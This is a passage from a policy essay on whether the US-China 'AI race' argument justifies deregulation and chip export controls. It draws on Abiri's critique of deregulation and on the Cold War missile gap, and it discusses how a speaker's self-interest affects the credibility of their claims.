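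The postponement lasted 12 days. The order that Trump issued on 2 June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The episode seems to have shortened the review but did not prevent it. In a poll that Kahn cites, 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release, although the Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for such rules.

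### Selling chips to beat China

The argument gives even less guidance on whether to sell chips to China, because Dario Amodei uses it to call for tighter export controls, while Sacks and Nvidia use it to call for more sales. Both sides accept that there is a race and that America should win it, so they have to settle their disagreement with evidence about the effects of export controls.

That evidence is mixed. At a Johns Hopkins debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund defended the controls by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. He also said Chinese developers had to use twice the computing power to get the same results. But according to Phenomenal World (2025), the controls from Biden's time may just as easily have pushed Chinese companies to innovate as held them back.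 R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated controls encouraged other countries to replace American technology with local products.

Export controls may both slow Chinese AI for several years and give China a stronger reason to build a chip industry that the controls can't restrict later. Which effect matters more depends on when the decisive period comes. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 has good reason to want controls now, while someone who expects ordinary competition until 2045 has more reason to worry about losing customers.

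American policy on chip exports to China has gone back and forth. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars of stock and orders. The government allowed sales again that summer, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. Opponents said this would help China catch up, while supporters said it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

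Chinese companies have apparently ordered few H200s, so the chip has not created much dependence so far. In 2025 the Chinese government had already summoned Nvidia over an alleged security weakness in its chips, which Nvidia denied. UTS (2025) expected the government to ban American chips from official purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency. This counts against Sacks's idea that China will stop building its own chips if it can buy American ones. But the earlier controls may have made his policy harder to carry out, because China has been cut off once and has good reason to expect it to happen again.

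### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if there were a race, leaving aside whether there is one. He says it would do so only if a lead lasted, safety rules slowed developers down considerably, and the extra speed did more for national security than the rules would have done.

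Abiri rejects all three. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, which is too fast for a temporary speedup to bring a lasting advantage. He expects deregulation to leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

His case is weakest on whether rules slow developers down. He argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, and says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Those companies also benefited from subsidies and much cheaper batteries. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This suggests that AI safety rules might do little to hurt competitiveness, but it doesn't show that they would speed up development.

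If Abiri is right on all three points, a country would be better off keeping its safety rules whatever its rival did, and governments that drop them are making a mistake. The phrase "mutually assured deregulation" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country drops its rules because the other might. But a prisoner's dilemma requires some real advantage from deregulating alone, so Abiri's evidence fits a policy error better. That is fairly good news, because one government can correct an error without waiting for the other.

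Abiri thinks something similar happens in Beijing. China's 2023 rules for generative AI kept strict limits on content but dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But Abiri admits that the evidence about Chinese motives is circumstantial because officials deliberate in private. It is also unlikely that China was copying American deregulation, since it relaxed its draft in July 2023, while the Biden administration was preparing to require more from American developers.

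### Talk, investment and response

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors worry that believing in a race could create one. Americans say that China is racing and spend more to stay ahead. The spending alarms China, which responds with a build-up, and Americans then take the build-up as proof that they were right. There is evidence for each step, though it is stronger for some than for others.

The arms-race argument influenced American policy. Biden's senior advisers told Axios reporters in private that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after officials and contractors had repeatedly warned about China. Companies spend far more than that on data centres, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft compete with each other for customers and would probably have spent much of that money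 even without a Chinese rival.

There is also some evidence that Chinese officials and researchers were alarmed. In July 2023, nine months after the chip controls began, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to master advanced chips and basic software.

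The White House published its 2025 plan while Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was attending an AI conference in Shanghai. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, which Transformer reports through one American witness, but it suggests that American talk of a race may do harm that spending figures would not show, by weakening the people in China most likely to support an agreement.

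China's response is easiest to see in chips. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Hass (2026) says that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to push harder for a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the controls, better software and models that need less computing power. Rhodium Group calls the exchange of American controls and Chinese countermeasures a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait.

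Some of this would have happened anyway. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, which probably sped up an existing project. China was also responding mainly to American actions rather than American rhetoric. Quiet restrictions on chip sales would have alarmed Beijing too, and speeches about a race might have alarmed it much less if the United States had kept selling China all the chips it wanted.

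China doesn't seem to have begun the state-led sprint to superintelligence that the strongest version of the story predicts. So there is good evidence of action and reaction over chips, but little so far that American talk has created a Chinese race to superintelligence. China could still start one later, as Rendall and colleagues warn, and it would be difficult to reverse.

### The missile gap

Something like this happened during the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, with a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American politicians and journalists began warning of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used the claim against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. Estimates of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviets had, or would soon have, turned out to be far too high.

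| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist, 1958, forecast for 1961 | 1,000 |
| US intelligence, 1958, possible by 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US intelligence, June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| US intelligence, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | about 4 |

The United States had dozens of such missiles by late 1961, as well as missile submarines and a much larger bomber force, so the gap was in its favour. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that there was no Soviet lead. The administration still expanded the missile programme, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

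The false estimates were only part of the cause of what looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Soviet leadership also had to back down over Cuba in 1962, and its military had its own reasons to want more missiles. Nikita Khrushchev had helped create the scare by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. A Chinese company that exaggerates how close its models are to American ones may cause similar alarm in Washington.

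The comparison is less helpful in two ways. Satellites could photograph missile sites, which is largely how the Americans found out they were wrong, but they can't photograph a plan to build superintelligence. Also, people who believed in the missile gap thought the United States was behind, so evidence that it was ahead undermined their case. But Trump postponed the order on AI testing because the United States was ahead. If being ahead and being behind are both treated as reasons to hurry, better measurements of who is leading can't end the argument.

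### What motives can prove

Defenders of the arms-race argument can fairly reply that a claim may be true even if the people making it profit from it, as when vaccine makers say that vaccines work. China could be trying to build superintelligence even if everyone who said so owned shares in Palantir. Evidence that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect its investments doesn't establish how quickly American labs would lose their lead under SB 1047.

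A speaker's interest affects how much hearing a claim should change a listener's mind. Suppose a lobbyist would warn about China 95 percent of the time if the danger were real and 90 percent of the time if it were not. Someone who put the chance that the danger is real at 50 percent should raise it only to about 51 percent after hearing the warning. The lobbyist's interest makes the warning very weak evidence, but it is no reason to go below 50 percent, which would require evidence about China.

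Statements that go against a speaker's interests are more credible. Most of Biden's advisers did not stand to get rich from chip controls, so their fear of China was probably sincere. But sincere people can all be wrong, especially if they read the same reports and used to work in the same offices. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mainly invested in energy, chips and data centres. This suggests that he believes his forecast, but it also gives him a financial reason to want governments to act on it.

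People can find a self-interested motive for almost any position. Anthropic and OpenAI supported voluntary testing that might have delayed their own models, but one could say that they expected the tests to hurt their competitors more. Some critics of the race also have an interest in their position, because they work for organisations whose funding depends on concern about AI risk.

Motives are more useful for explaining why a weak argument is popular, or why a company uses it for one policy and ignores it for another. If a company mentions China whenever it wants fewer rules but never when it wants to sell chips to China, it is fair to doubt that China is its main concern. That pattern is a good reason to ask for the evidence behind a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

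During the missile gap debate, the American Air Force, Army and Navy each gave an estimate of the Soviet missile force that suited its own budget. In June 1961 the Air Force, which stood to get most of the new missiles, gave a higher estimate than the CIA did. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, correctly thought the Soviets had only a few missiles.
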